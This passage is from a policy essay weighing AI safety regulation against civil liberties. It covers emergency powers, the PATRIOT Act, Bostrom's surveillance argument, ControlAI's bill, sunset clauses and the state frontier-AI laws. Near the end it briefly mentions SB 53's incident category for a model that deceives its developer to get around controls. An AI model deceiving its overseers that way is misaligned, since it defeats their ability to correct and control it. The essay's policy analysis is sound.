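Philosophers who defend such principles usually apply them more narrowly. John Rawls wanted citizens to settle constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice using reasons others could accept, including uncontroversial scientific findings, but he didn't ask this for every ordinary law. On this reading, a duty to file a safety report needs only the usual justification, but a law that restricts speech or lets officials search homes needs more than a disputed forecast. Most of Tokson's precedents, such as climate policy, are ordinary regulation. Pandemic lockdowns did restrict basic freedoms,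 and people fought over them much more bitterly.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept something like this narrower version, since they say a forecast needs less justification when less is at stake. They still have to account for the people a dangerous model would put at risk, who never agreed to that risk and could reasonably reject the developer's belief that the model is safe. Nobody thinks a company should be free to store explosives beside a school until the parents prove the explosives will go off. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that explosives are already known to be dangerous. But then the dispute is again about the evidence of danger, which the principle can't settle.

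### The ratchet effect

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that American government expands in a war or depression because people demand action, then shrinks only partly afterward. This pattern is known as the ratchet effect. Agencies look for new work when a crisis ends, and people get used to powers that once shocked them. Old laws also remain available for new purposes. In 1917 Congress passed a law giving the president wartime control over trade with the enemy. Franklin Roosevelt used it in 1933, when the United States was at peace, to close every bank in the country.

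In 2023 President Biden similarly used the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War, to make AI developers report their largest training runs. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in 2025.

Higgs's theory is hard to test because governments also grew as countries became richer and their populations aged, and nobody can observe how large governments would have become without the crises. Governments do give up some emergency powers completely. The United States stopped rationing meat soon after the Second World War, and governments that closed schools during the COVID-19 pandemic reopened them.

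The USA PATRIOT Act is a better test than most because Congress had to decide repeatedly whether to keep parts of it. Congress passed the act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some members were uneasy about its surveillance powers, so 16 of those powers had sunset clauses, meaning they would expire on 31 December 2005 unless Congress renewed them.

After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent in March 2006. The remaining two kept expiry dates. One let investigators follow a suspect from phone to phone without a new court order each time. The other, section 215, let the FBI demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. Congress renewed both several times, mostly without changing them.

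Meanwhile the government had stretched section 215 to cover the records of nearly all American phone calls. In May 2006 a secret court accepted that these records could be "relevant" because investigators might need to search them later. The public found out in June 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

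Both powers lapsed on 1 June 2015 because the Senate couldn't agree on a renewal. Congress restored them the next day in a law that also ended the bulk collection of phone records. They lapsed again in March 2020, and the House, the Senate and the president couldn't agree on terms for restoring them. Investigators could keep using them only in cases that had begun before the lapse.

This is roughly what Higgs would predict. Fourteen of the powers became permanent in less than five years, and the other two lasted more than 18 years. But the count gives every power equal weight, and several of the 14 were fairly harmless, such as one that let investigators obtain voicemail with an ordinary warrant. The threat of terrorism also remained, so keeping a useful power wasn't necessarily an abuse.

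The act also let police search property and tell the owner only afterward, and this power had no expiry date. In the year to September 2010, investigators made 3,970 requests under it. Only 37 were for terrorism cases, and about three-quarters were for drug cases. The attacks had helped the provision pass, but Congress had written it to cover any crime, so police could legally use it mainly for cases unrelated to terrorism.

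AI could produce a stronger ratchet than terrorism did. The crises Higgs studied ended, but *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that people will call for more and stricter regulation as AI becomes more capable. If so, there would be no return to normal during which legislators could repeal the rules. So far, legislators have mostly loosened or delayed AI rules. Colorado replaced its act with a lighter one, the EU postponed its high-risk duties, and New York cut back the RAISE Act. But none of these was an emergency law, so they are a poor guide to what legislators would do after an AI system killed thousands of people.

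### Bostrom's black ball

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains why preventing catastrophe might require surveillance. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. As an example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

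Nick Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing things nearly everyone condemns, and no authority can make countries cooperate. People also have every sort of motive, and a few would destroy the world if they could.

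Suppose a billion people could build a weapon that would devastate civilization, and one in a million of them wanted to use it. Police would have to stop 1,000 people. If they caught 99% of them, ten would still succeed, so ordinary policing would not be enough. Bostrom therefore imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while software scans the recordings and alerts officials to anything suspicious. He offers this as an illustration of what stopping such a weapon might require, but he told UnHerd that a global surveillance state nobody could overthrow might itself count as an existential catastrophe.

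The argument depends on how many people can do the dangerous thing. If only ten companies can train a frontier model, inspectors can watch those ten and leave everyone else alone. Supporters of early regulation can even use the hypothesis to defend liberty, since keeping a dangerous ability in a few hands may avoid the need to watch billions of people later, as long as the ability doesn't spread anyway.

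### Disclosure and licensing

A disclosure law limits the freedom of a few large companies to keep secrets about their products. Officials can enforce it mostly by reading documents and investigating missing or false ones, which doesn't require watching the public.

Even so, legislators can extend disclosure laws in ways that threaten speech. In 2022 California required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. A federal appeals court decided in 2024 that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies speak about contested political subjects. A disclosure law about a model's ability to design pathogens is much less open to that objection than one about its political opinions.

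Licensing affects more people because it directly restricts developers and also determines which models the public can use. Millions of people now use these models to get information and write. An office that can refuse a license for an unsafe model may come to treat offensive or unwelcome answers as unsafe. China's rules for public chatbots require the security assessment that Baidu waited to pass, and they also require companies to uphold "core socialist values".

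Democratic governments care about what chatbots say too. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order covers only government purchases, so companies can still sell any model to everyone else. A licensing office under the president's control would give him much more influence over what models say. Legislators could reduce the danger by listing the few model abilities that justify refusing a license, instead of requiring "safety" in general, and by letting developers appeal to a court.

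### Publishing model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. Limits on publishing weights restrict the developer, but also the people Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind: university researchers, small companies and people who don't want to send their private documents to OpenAI.

Limits on publishing a model's weights are simple to enforce before publication, because officials need only watch the few developers capable of building the most powerful models. Afterward, the weights may be on thousands of private computers, and a government that wanted to remove them would have to search those computers or monitor what people download. So a limit on publishing could become a ban on possession, which would be far more intrusive.

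The United States has tried to control published software before. Its export rules used to treat strong encryption as a weapon, and in 1993 it began a criminal investigation of Phil Zimmermann, whose encryption program PGP had spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996, and the government later relaxed most of its restrictions, partly because businesses needed encryption. In 2000 a federal appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

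From the New World's *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism* claims that such AI controls are unconstitutional, but that determined bureaucrats would impose them anyway. The constitutional claim is too confident, because a court might treat a model's weights differently from source code. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, while weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read. The title is also wrong, since several people discussed below who want AI regulation disagree with it.

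### Monitoring computing power: a British bill

Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill shows what broader controls might look like in law. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Private members' bills like this one rarely become law. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government wouldn't support the bill but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

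The published draft of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would let the home secretary designate companies that supply AI computing power. Designated companies would have to record who each customer is, how much computing power they receive and, if the company knows, what it is for. Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report customers it suspects of breaking the act.

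The draft sets no minimum for these records, so a designated company would have to register a student who rented one chip for an afternoon. Registering such small customers does nothing for safety. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so even a developer with 1,000 of them would need about eight years to reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A minimum of several hundred chips would protect nearly all ordinary customers' privacy, although officials would have to watch for developers who split their work among many accounts.

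Banks already have to report suspicious customers. American banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million such reports in fiscal year 2023. Banks report too much because they can get into serious trouble for failing to report a criminal, but rarely for reporting an innocent customer. Suppliers of computing power would have the same incentive if they had to report suspicious customers.

The draft gives the home secretary other powers. Inspectors could enter business premises, though not homes, to copy records and test AI systems, and they wouldn't need a warrant. The home secretary could order a developer to stop work, even if it had broken no rule, if she or he reasonably believed that one of its systems was approaching a dangerous level of ability. The order would last up to six months, and the home secretary could renew it any number of times by giving Parliament a statement of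 reasons, without a vote.

Some of these powers would be easier to expand than to reduce. The home secretary can add a supplier to the register of designated companies by notifying the supplier, but needs Parliament's approval to remove one. The home secretary can also extend the draft to more resources unless Parliament objects. One clause seems meant to require a vote before the home secretary bans further kinds of research, but it mistakenly refers to itself, so it may not do so. The act also has no expiry date.

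The draft's criminal offenses are also broad. An individual who intentionally or recklessly helps to develop superintelligence could go to prison for life, and the draft counts work designed to improve an AI system's ability to hack, manipulate people or acquire money as such help. A security company that trained an agent to break into clients' networks with their permission might be committing a crime, and it couldn't defend itself by showing that the work was useful.

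ControlAI's bill does include some safeguards. Officials could use the information they collect only to carry out or enforce the act, which would prevent the kind of spread to other uses seen with delayed-notice searches. The home secretary would have to explain why new precautions for developers went no further than necessary. The bans would also apply to the government, so it couldn't forbid companies to build superintelligence and then build its own. Parliament could fix most of the remaining faults by adding a minimum size, warrants, and votes on renewals, while keeping nearly everything the bill's supporters want it to do.

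### A global ban

The draft would also require the home secretary to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence, with inspections and measures to get other countries to join. Such a ban limits everyone's freedom to use whatever the technology would have offered, including the freedom of people whose governments never consulted them.

Critics sometimes say that only a world dictatorship could enforce an AI ban. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* answers that people once made the same argument against controlling nuclear weapons, yet countries mostly contained them without a world government. This is a good reply to the claim that a ban must lead to tyranny, but the nuclear example is less reassuring about what enforcement would involve. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons, and a mistaken belief that Iraq was hiding banned weapons helped lead to the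 2003 invasion.

A ban on superintelligence would also get harder to enforce over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for ten years, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3 × 10²¹, which a single H100 chip could perform in three months. Inspectors could begin by visiting large data centers, but they would eventually have to watch everyone who owned one such chip. A ban might slow the trend by stopping some of the research behind it. Governments could slow it further by forbidding scientists to publish better training methods, but that would itself be a serious restriction.

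A ban that lasts a few years therefore needs something like nuclear inspections, while a permanent one could end up close to Bostrom's wearable cameras. Bostrom is far from endorsing a permanent ban. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that for people alive today, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

### Tyranny without safety laws

The liberty objection is incomplete if it counts only the dangers of regulation, because AI could help a government control its people whether or not anyone passes a safety law. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees to watch 16.4 million people. Suppose each person says and writes 15,000 words a day, and an AI system can read a million words for $1. Reading everything would cost about $90 million a year, or roughly $1,000 per Stasi employee. The government would still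 have to record the words, but it would no longer need a large staff to read them.

AI could also remove a check on dictators, who have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them. In October 1989 the security forces in Leipzig let about 70,000 protesters march without firing on them. A ruler with automated police and soldiers wouldn't have to worry that they might hold their fire. A company whose AI systems did most of the country's work and defended it from attack wouldn't have to worry about this either, and voters couldn't remove its directors.

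Tabarrok's commenters argued about which danger was greater. Rudi C accused supporters of strict regulation of never having lived under totalitarianism. Wei Dai replied that he arguably had. He hoped a pause would give people time to work out how to keep advanced AI from leading to totalitarianism. When another commenter suggested that the Soviet Union would have survived with modern computers, Wei Dai called this pure speculation, since nobody was even trying to run a planned economy with them.

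Rudi C's best reply was that the politically likely pause would be selective. Governments and their favored companies would keep developing AI in secret while everyone else stopped, which would concentrate power. Kokotajlo, who has the same fear about big companies, agreed that a selective pause was a real danger. But he supports some kinds of regulation, most clearly public reports on companies' internal systems, because he thinks they make totalitarianism less likely. Wei Dai's argument therefore supports a pause that also binds armies and intelligence agencies, which would be much harder to negotiate and verify than one that binds only companies.

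Some legislators also want AI laws to protect rights. Sobel chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which published a report on AI six days after he introduced his bill. Witnesses had warned the committee that Britain's light regulation would fail to protect people, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights*. The committee agrees in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. It says that people often can't find out how AI contributed to a decision about them, or challenge the result, and that the law mostly holds the users of AI systems responsible instead of their designers.

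The committee wants companies and public bodies to tell people when AI significantly affects them. It also wants to ban some uses, including subliminal manipulation and improper use of biometric data, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. These proposals satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor's principle fairly easily because they concern harms that people can already observe. If applied to the police, they would also limit surveillance tools. The EU's AI Act, by comparison, exempts systems that governments use only for military, defense or national security purposes.

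Some dispute that Britain needs a new law for this. According to Mondaq, the privacy regulator told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy weren't "insurmountable under the current legislation." The government had until 14 November to respond to the committee, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* complains that the deadline passed without any commitments.

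The committee also recommends powers that are open to the liberty objection. A new regulator would approve high-risk systems in advance and could order others off the market, and Parliament would forbid the development of superintelligence. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, doubt that one body could understand every industry. The committee wants the regulator to be independent, whereas ControlAI would give its powers to the home secretary, who is also responsible for the police. For anyone worried about tyranny, that difference may matter more than the exact list of powers.

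Officials can already intervene in AI through older laws, such as the export controls they used against Anthropic's Fable 5, so opposing all AI laws wouldn't prevent government intervention. A statute that defines when officials may intervene and gives the company a hearing could reduce their arbitrary power.

Someone who fears tyranny from either source should therefore want public disclosure, since it exposes secret projects and intrudes on almost nobody. The liberty objection barely applies to a disclosure law limited to dangerous abilities. It is a good reason to oppose a licensing law with a vague safety standard, a ban on possessing model weights, or a register of everyone who rents a chip, although legislators could address much of the objection by narrowing the license and the register. A permanent global ban is the hardest to defend against it, because the number of people to watch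 would grow as AI became cheaper to build, however well the ban was drafted.

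## Rules designed to be revised

A bad rule or a dangerous power is less of a risk when the legislature can correct its mistakes. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of Oxford and Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich rely on this in The Regulatory Review when they argue that lawmakers get more than one chance to regulate AI. They don't think waiting is safer, because AI keeps shaping society in the meantime. They compare waiting to letting pollution run its course before starting to clean up.

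They worry that early rules will address the wrong danger. When steam trains were new, they write, the authorities feared that passengers would die from lack of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the boilers, which could explode. Boilers also exploded on American steamboats, and there Congress did revise its rules. Its first boiler law, in 1838, was too weak to stop the explosions, and hundreds of passengers died before it passed a much stricter one in 1852.

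An invented example shows how much the ability to revise a law is worth. Suppose a law has a 60% chance of doing 3 units of good a year and a 40% chance of doing 6 units of harm a year. If nobody can ever change it, it does 6 units of net harm on average over ten years, and a legislature shouldn't pass it. If the legislature would repeal a harmful version after two years but keep a good one for all ten, the law does 13.2 units of net good on average (0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 12). The law is worth passing as long as the legislature would repeal a harmful version within seven and a half years.

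Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser concede that rules tend to persist even when there is new evidence for changing them, because agreement is hard to reach and institutions prefer stability. AI laws have so far been an exception. The EU, Colorado and New York all rewrote or postponed theirs before the main duties took effect. But these changes can't have come from experience with the rules, because nobody had yet applied them. In the EU's case, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser report, commentators saw the influence of the Trump administration, which had pressed Europe to go easier on large American companies. Allowing legislators to revise rules in response to evidence therefore also lets them do so under political pressure.

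### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026), both of the Institute for Law & AI, argue that governments should prepare to regulate AI before they decide whether to do it. Their strategy applies option value to the state. A government would avoid heavy rules for now and use the time to acquire the information, staff and legal tools to write good ones later.

The essay makes four assumptions. The first is that AI may bring a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years. The second is that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them. The third is that a technology with so much military importance will inevitably need some government oversight. The fourth is that a government needs years to build competent oversight, so it can't wait until the systems exist. The essay doesn't try to justify the first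 assumption, and is written for people who think it at least possible.

Under their plan, developers would send sensitive test results and security details to a federal agency and publish the rest. Employees could warn the government about a serious danger without fear of retaliation, even if their employer had broken no law. Winter and Bullock cite Anthropic's Mythos model, which found thousands of unknown flaws in software, and think a company could probably have legally released such a model without warning. The government would also give more money and a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models and has about a tenth of the funding of its British counterpart. The government would write voluntary security standards to protect models from spies, and let agencies update the definition of a frontier model.

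Winter and Bullock say that all this would place only "negligible burdens" on AI companies. The claim is most convincing for reporting. They describe a rule proposed by the Biden administration as requiring about five companies to send one email each every few months. The Commerce Department's estimate was much higher than that suggests, at 5,000 hours of work a year across all the companies, but at $200 an hour this comes to only $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the details but didn't object to the basic idea.

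Other measures would demand more of companies. Winter and Bullock admit that audits are a heavier burden than reports. Protecting a model from a foreign intelligence service could require isolated networks and limits on which researchers may see which work, both of which would slow research. The standards would be voluntary, but Winter and Bullock suggest requiring them for federal contracts, so a company that needed those contracts would have little choice. The delay to research isn't negligible, though better security may well be worth it.

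They are less careful with public money. They think governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, because even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost "a thousand times over". Suppose the difference between a good and a bad transition to advanced AI is worth ten years of the world's output, or roughly $1,000 trillion. A program with a 5% chance of improving the odds of a good transition by 0.01 percentage points is then worth $5 billion. That is 50 times the cost of a $100 million testing office, but only half the cost of a $10 billion one. The larger office would need a 5% chance of improving the odds by 20 percentage points to be worth a thousand times its cost. Someone who counts extinction as a greater loss will get larger numbers, but will still have to choose between programs.

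### Objections from both sides

A libertarian may accept that a report costs little and still object to what it could lead to. Bullock (2026) himself worries that a government with a new tool may start to see problems that don't exist. Suppose a new agency raises the chance of a needless licensing law from 10% to 15%, and the law would cost $100 billion in lost products. The agency then has an expected cost of $5 billion on top of any paperwork costs.

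Winter and Bullock reply that a frightened public will demand regulation anyway, and that an unprepared government will do it badly. If the agency's expertise halved the cost of a needless law, the expected cost would fall from $10 billion to $7.5 billion, even though the law would be more likely. So the dispute is about whether the agency would raise the likelihood of a needless law more than it would reduce the law's cost, and nobody has measured either effect. The government's use of export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 shows that officials without suitable powers will improvise, which supports Winter and Bullock, but it is only one case.

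Libertarians can also reject the third assumption. Winter and Bullock defend it by pointing out that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. That supports a rule against owning a particular weapon, like the laws governments already have against biological ones, but it doesn't show that the developer of a general-purpose tool needs a supervisor. For that, they also need to claim that one AI system could provide many kinds of weapon at once, or act without its owner's permission.

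People who expect disaster have the opposite complaint. The AI researcher David Krueger helped set up Britain's AI institute, which Winter and Bullock admire. He has since called many methods for dealing with AI risk "silly", according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, and he wants governments to end the race to build superintelligence. Winter and Bullock answer that sweeping bans have no realistic chance of passing soon, so even people who want them should support lighter measures in the meantime.

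That answer doesn't address timing. If competent oversight takes five years to build and dangerous systems arrive in three, the government may understand the danger without being able to stop it. Winter and Bullock accept that most of the preparation will have been unnecessary if AI stops improving. Their strategy works best if the danger comes after the government is ready, with enough warning for the government to act.

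### Laws that expire

The best-known case for sunset clauses comes from finance. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues in "Regulating in the Dark" that Congress passes major financial laws after a crisis, before anyone properly understands what went wrong, and finds them very hard to repeal. In an earlier study of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, she found that existing research gave little support to several of its rules, including limits on the other services auditors could sell to their clients. She proposes requiring legislators to reconsider crisis laws after a few years and letting regulators grant exemptions in the meantime.

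John Coffee of Columbia disagrees. Investors are numerous and scattered, so they can rarely get a reform passed except after a crisis, while banks have lobbyists working all the time. If a law expires once the public has lost interest, the industry only has to prevent a vote to renew it. Both arguments apply to AI. Congress might write a careless law in the weeks after an AI disaster, and AI companies would have plenty of money to spend on lobbying against the renewal of a good one five years later.

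Legislatures don't always renew what expires. Common Cause, a campaign group that promoted sunset laws, counted about 1,500 state agencies that had gone through sunset reviews by the early 1980s. States had abolished nearly one in five and changed about a third. But many of the abolished agencies were minor, and about a dozen of the 36 states that adopted the reviews later repealed or suspended them, partly because the reviews took so much work.

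Congress has a less encouraging record. It renewed most of the PATRIOT Act's expiring powers, and it sometimes ignores expiry dates. The authorization for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, expired in 2013, but Congress kept funding the agency. A useful program can also expire without Congress intending it. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend a program under which federal inspectors checked security at about 3,200 high-risk chemical facilities. Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the program lapsed.

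Suppose the law in the earlier example expires after two years unless the legislature renews it for another eight:

| What the legislature does after two years | Average value of the law over ten years |
|---|---|
| Renews it whether it is good or bad | −6 |
| Never renews it | −1.2 |
| Renews 90% of good laws and 50% of bad ones | 2.2 |
| Renews only good laws | 13.2 |

An expiry date makes a law less harmful, but doesn't by itself make it worth passing. The benefit comes from telling good laws from bad ones, which is especially hard when the law is meant to prevent a rare catastrophe. If the risk is 2% a year, there is a 90% chance of five years without a catastrophe even if the law does nothing. Legislators reviewing the law would see what it had cost companies, but not whether it had prevented anything. Sunset clauses are better suited to intrusive powers, such as orders to stop research,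 because people can see how officials have used them.

### Definitions an agency can update

An agency can usually change a regulation faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. They use SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, to show how quickly a fixed definition can become outdated. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run had reportedly cost less than $6 million.

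The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have provided a partial remedy by having a state agency update the definition by regulation every year from 2027. But Winter and Bullock say that changing the cost threshold would have required a new bill. They think the bill's sponsors probably added the threshold to reassure startups that the law would never cover them. An agency that could change the figure quickly would have removed that assurance.

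California's current law, SB 53, defines the models it covers by training operations instead of dollars, but DeepSeek's base model would have fallen outside that definition too. By a common rule of thumb, training it took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the law's threshold of 10²⁶. Because ordinary training runs keep growing, the threshold can become too strict for harmless developers while remaining too lax for efficient ones.

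Letting an agency set the number creates a different risk, because officials could lower it to extend their authority or raise it to please the industry. Winter and Bullock would limit the power that legislators delegate and have elected officials supervise its use. They also warn that an agency can update only what the statute leaves open. The EU's AI Act lets officials revise many details, but they can't change its focus on models instead of the companies that make them. As a result, it is often unclear whether a developer that modifies a model has made a new one, with a new set of duties.

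### Duties triggered by a capability

A law can also impose requirements only once a model shows a specified ability. For example, if a model can find serious unknown flaws in widely used software, the law could require its developer to warn the government and give software makers time to fix them before releasing the model. Someone who doubts that AI will ever be able to design a biological weapon could accept a strict rule that applies only to models that can, because if the doubt is correct, the rule would never restrict any developer.

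The difficulty is that the test can be wrong. Suppose 2% of new models have the dangerous ability, and a test detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 18 dangerous ones and 49 harmless ones, so only about 27% of the flagged models would be dangerous. A flag could reasonably lead to more testing, but an automatic ban would mostly stop harmless models.

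The trigger may also come too late, as approval before release can. A developer can't measure an ability until the model has it, so somebody would have to test the model repeatedly during training, which would be much more intrusive than a single check before release. If the developer runs the tests itself, it has a reason not to test thoroughly.

### What the enacted laws contain

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier model laws that share one template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has no expiry date. But its legislators foresaw one limit of their definition, writing that smaller companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk and that new legislation might then be necessary.

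California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions every year, but only the legislature can act on its recommendations. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover its model, and whether outsiders can check this, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Both criteria favor counting the operations used in training over testing the model's abilities, even if abilities are a better guide to danger. The department accepted public comments until June 2026, and its first recommendations are due on 1 January 2027.

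SB 53 uses capability triggers, but each large developer writes its own. The developer must say how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what precautions would follow. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a developer breaks its own rules, but the developer can rewrite them as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, without violating the law.

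The law will also give legislators less evidence than they might expect. Most of its categories of "critical safety incident" require a death, an injury or catastrophic damage. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The Australian breach and the false police tip would probably not qualify, and lawyers could argue over whether the attack on Hugging Face would. From January 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. Legislators who rely on that summary could conclude that very little went wrong in 2026.

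New York gives its regulator more power. Governor Hochul had complained that the original RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can issue rules and must publish a yearly report on AI safety, as the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* explains. Fees from developers pay for it. The office could probably require more detailed safety plans, which would help with cursory plans like xAI's. But an agency with the power to implement a statute normally can't replace a number that legislators wrote into it.

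The Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect in January 2027 and requires audits starting a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The version the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has no expiry date and lets developers set their own capability thresholds. Under it, the state's emergency agency would send the legislature recommended changes starting in January 2029. Auditors could have no financial interest in the developer, and their pay couldn't depend on the result, but the developer would still choose them.

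That version of SB 315 would also let a developer comply by following future federal rules instead, but only if those rules were at least roughly as strict and required audits. If the federal rules later became too weak, the exemption would end. Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would stop applying once federal requirements overlapped with it, so a weak federal law could permanently replace a stronger state one.

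None of these provisions seems to have changed a rule yet. California's first review isn't due until January, and the other two laws aren't in force. No one knows yet whether built-in revision works better than ordinary politics.

### Deciding when to use the stronger powers

Winter and Bullock want governments to hold off on regulating until it is clearly necessary. Bullock admits he can't promise that everyone will agree when that is, and a commenter on his article called this the harder problem.

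People can disagree about when to adopt strict controls even if they see the same evidence. Suppose the controls would prevent a loss of 100 units. Someone who thinks the controls would themselves cause a loss of 1 unit should adopt them once the chance of the larger loss reaches 1%, but someone who thinks they would cause a loss of 20 should wait until that chance reaches 20%. After the break-ins of 2026, Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and President Trump settled for a voluntary accord. More reporting would narrow their disagreement about the danger, but not about how much loss the controls would cause.

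Who decides also matters. Winter and Bullock left broad emergency powers out of their plan because they fear abuse. They cite a dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, in which they think the government used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish the company for its lawful position in a contract negotiation. Their caution is reasonable, but it leaves a gap in the strategy. If a federal tester discovered an urgent danger, the agency might still have to wait for Congress to pass a law.

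The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would fill that gap, but they would come from the secretary of commerce, whom the president can fire at any time. An independent commission might not be an alternative for much longer, because, as another of Bullock's readers pointed out, the Supreme Court let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will in June 2026. A president who thought rules would give China the lead might never find a risk imminent, while one with a grudge against a company might do so too readily.

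A statute could name the dangerous abilities in advance, require independent testers to look for them, and impose a 60-day hold on any model that showed one. Congress would then have to vote on what happened next. The statute would also need a default in case Congress didn't vote. If the hold lapsed, a company could escape it by blocking the vote, as Coffee fears, but if it continued, officials could keep a harmless model off the market indefinitely.
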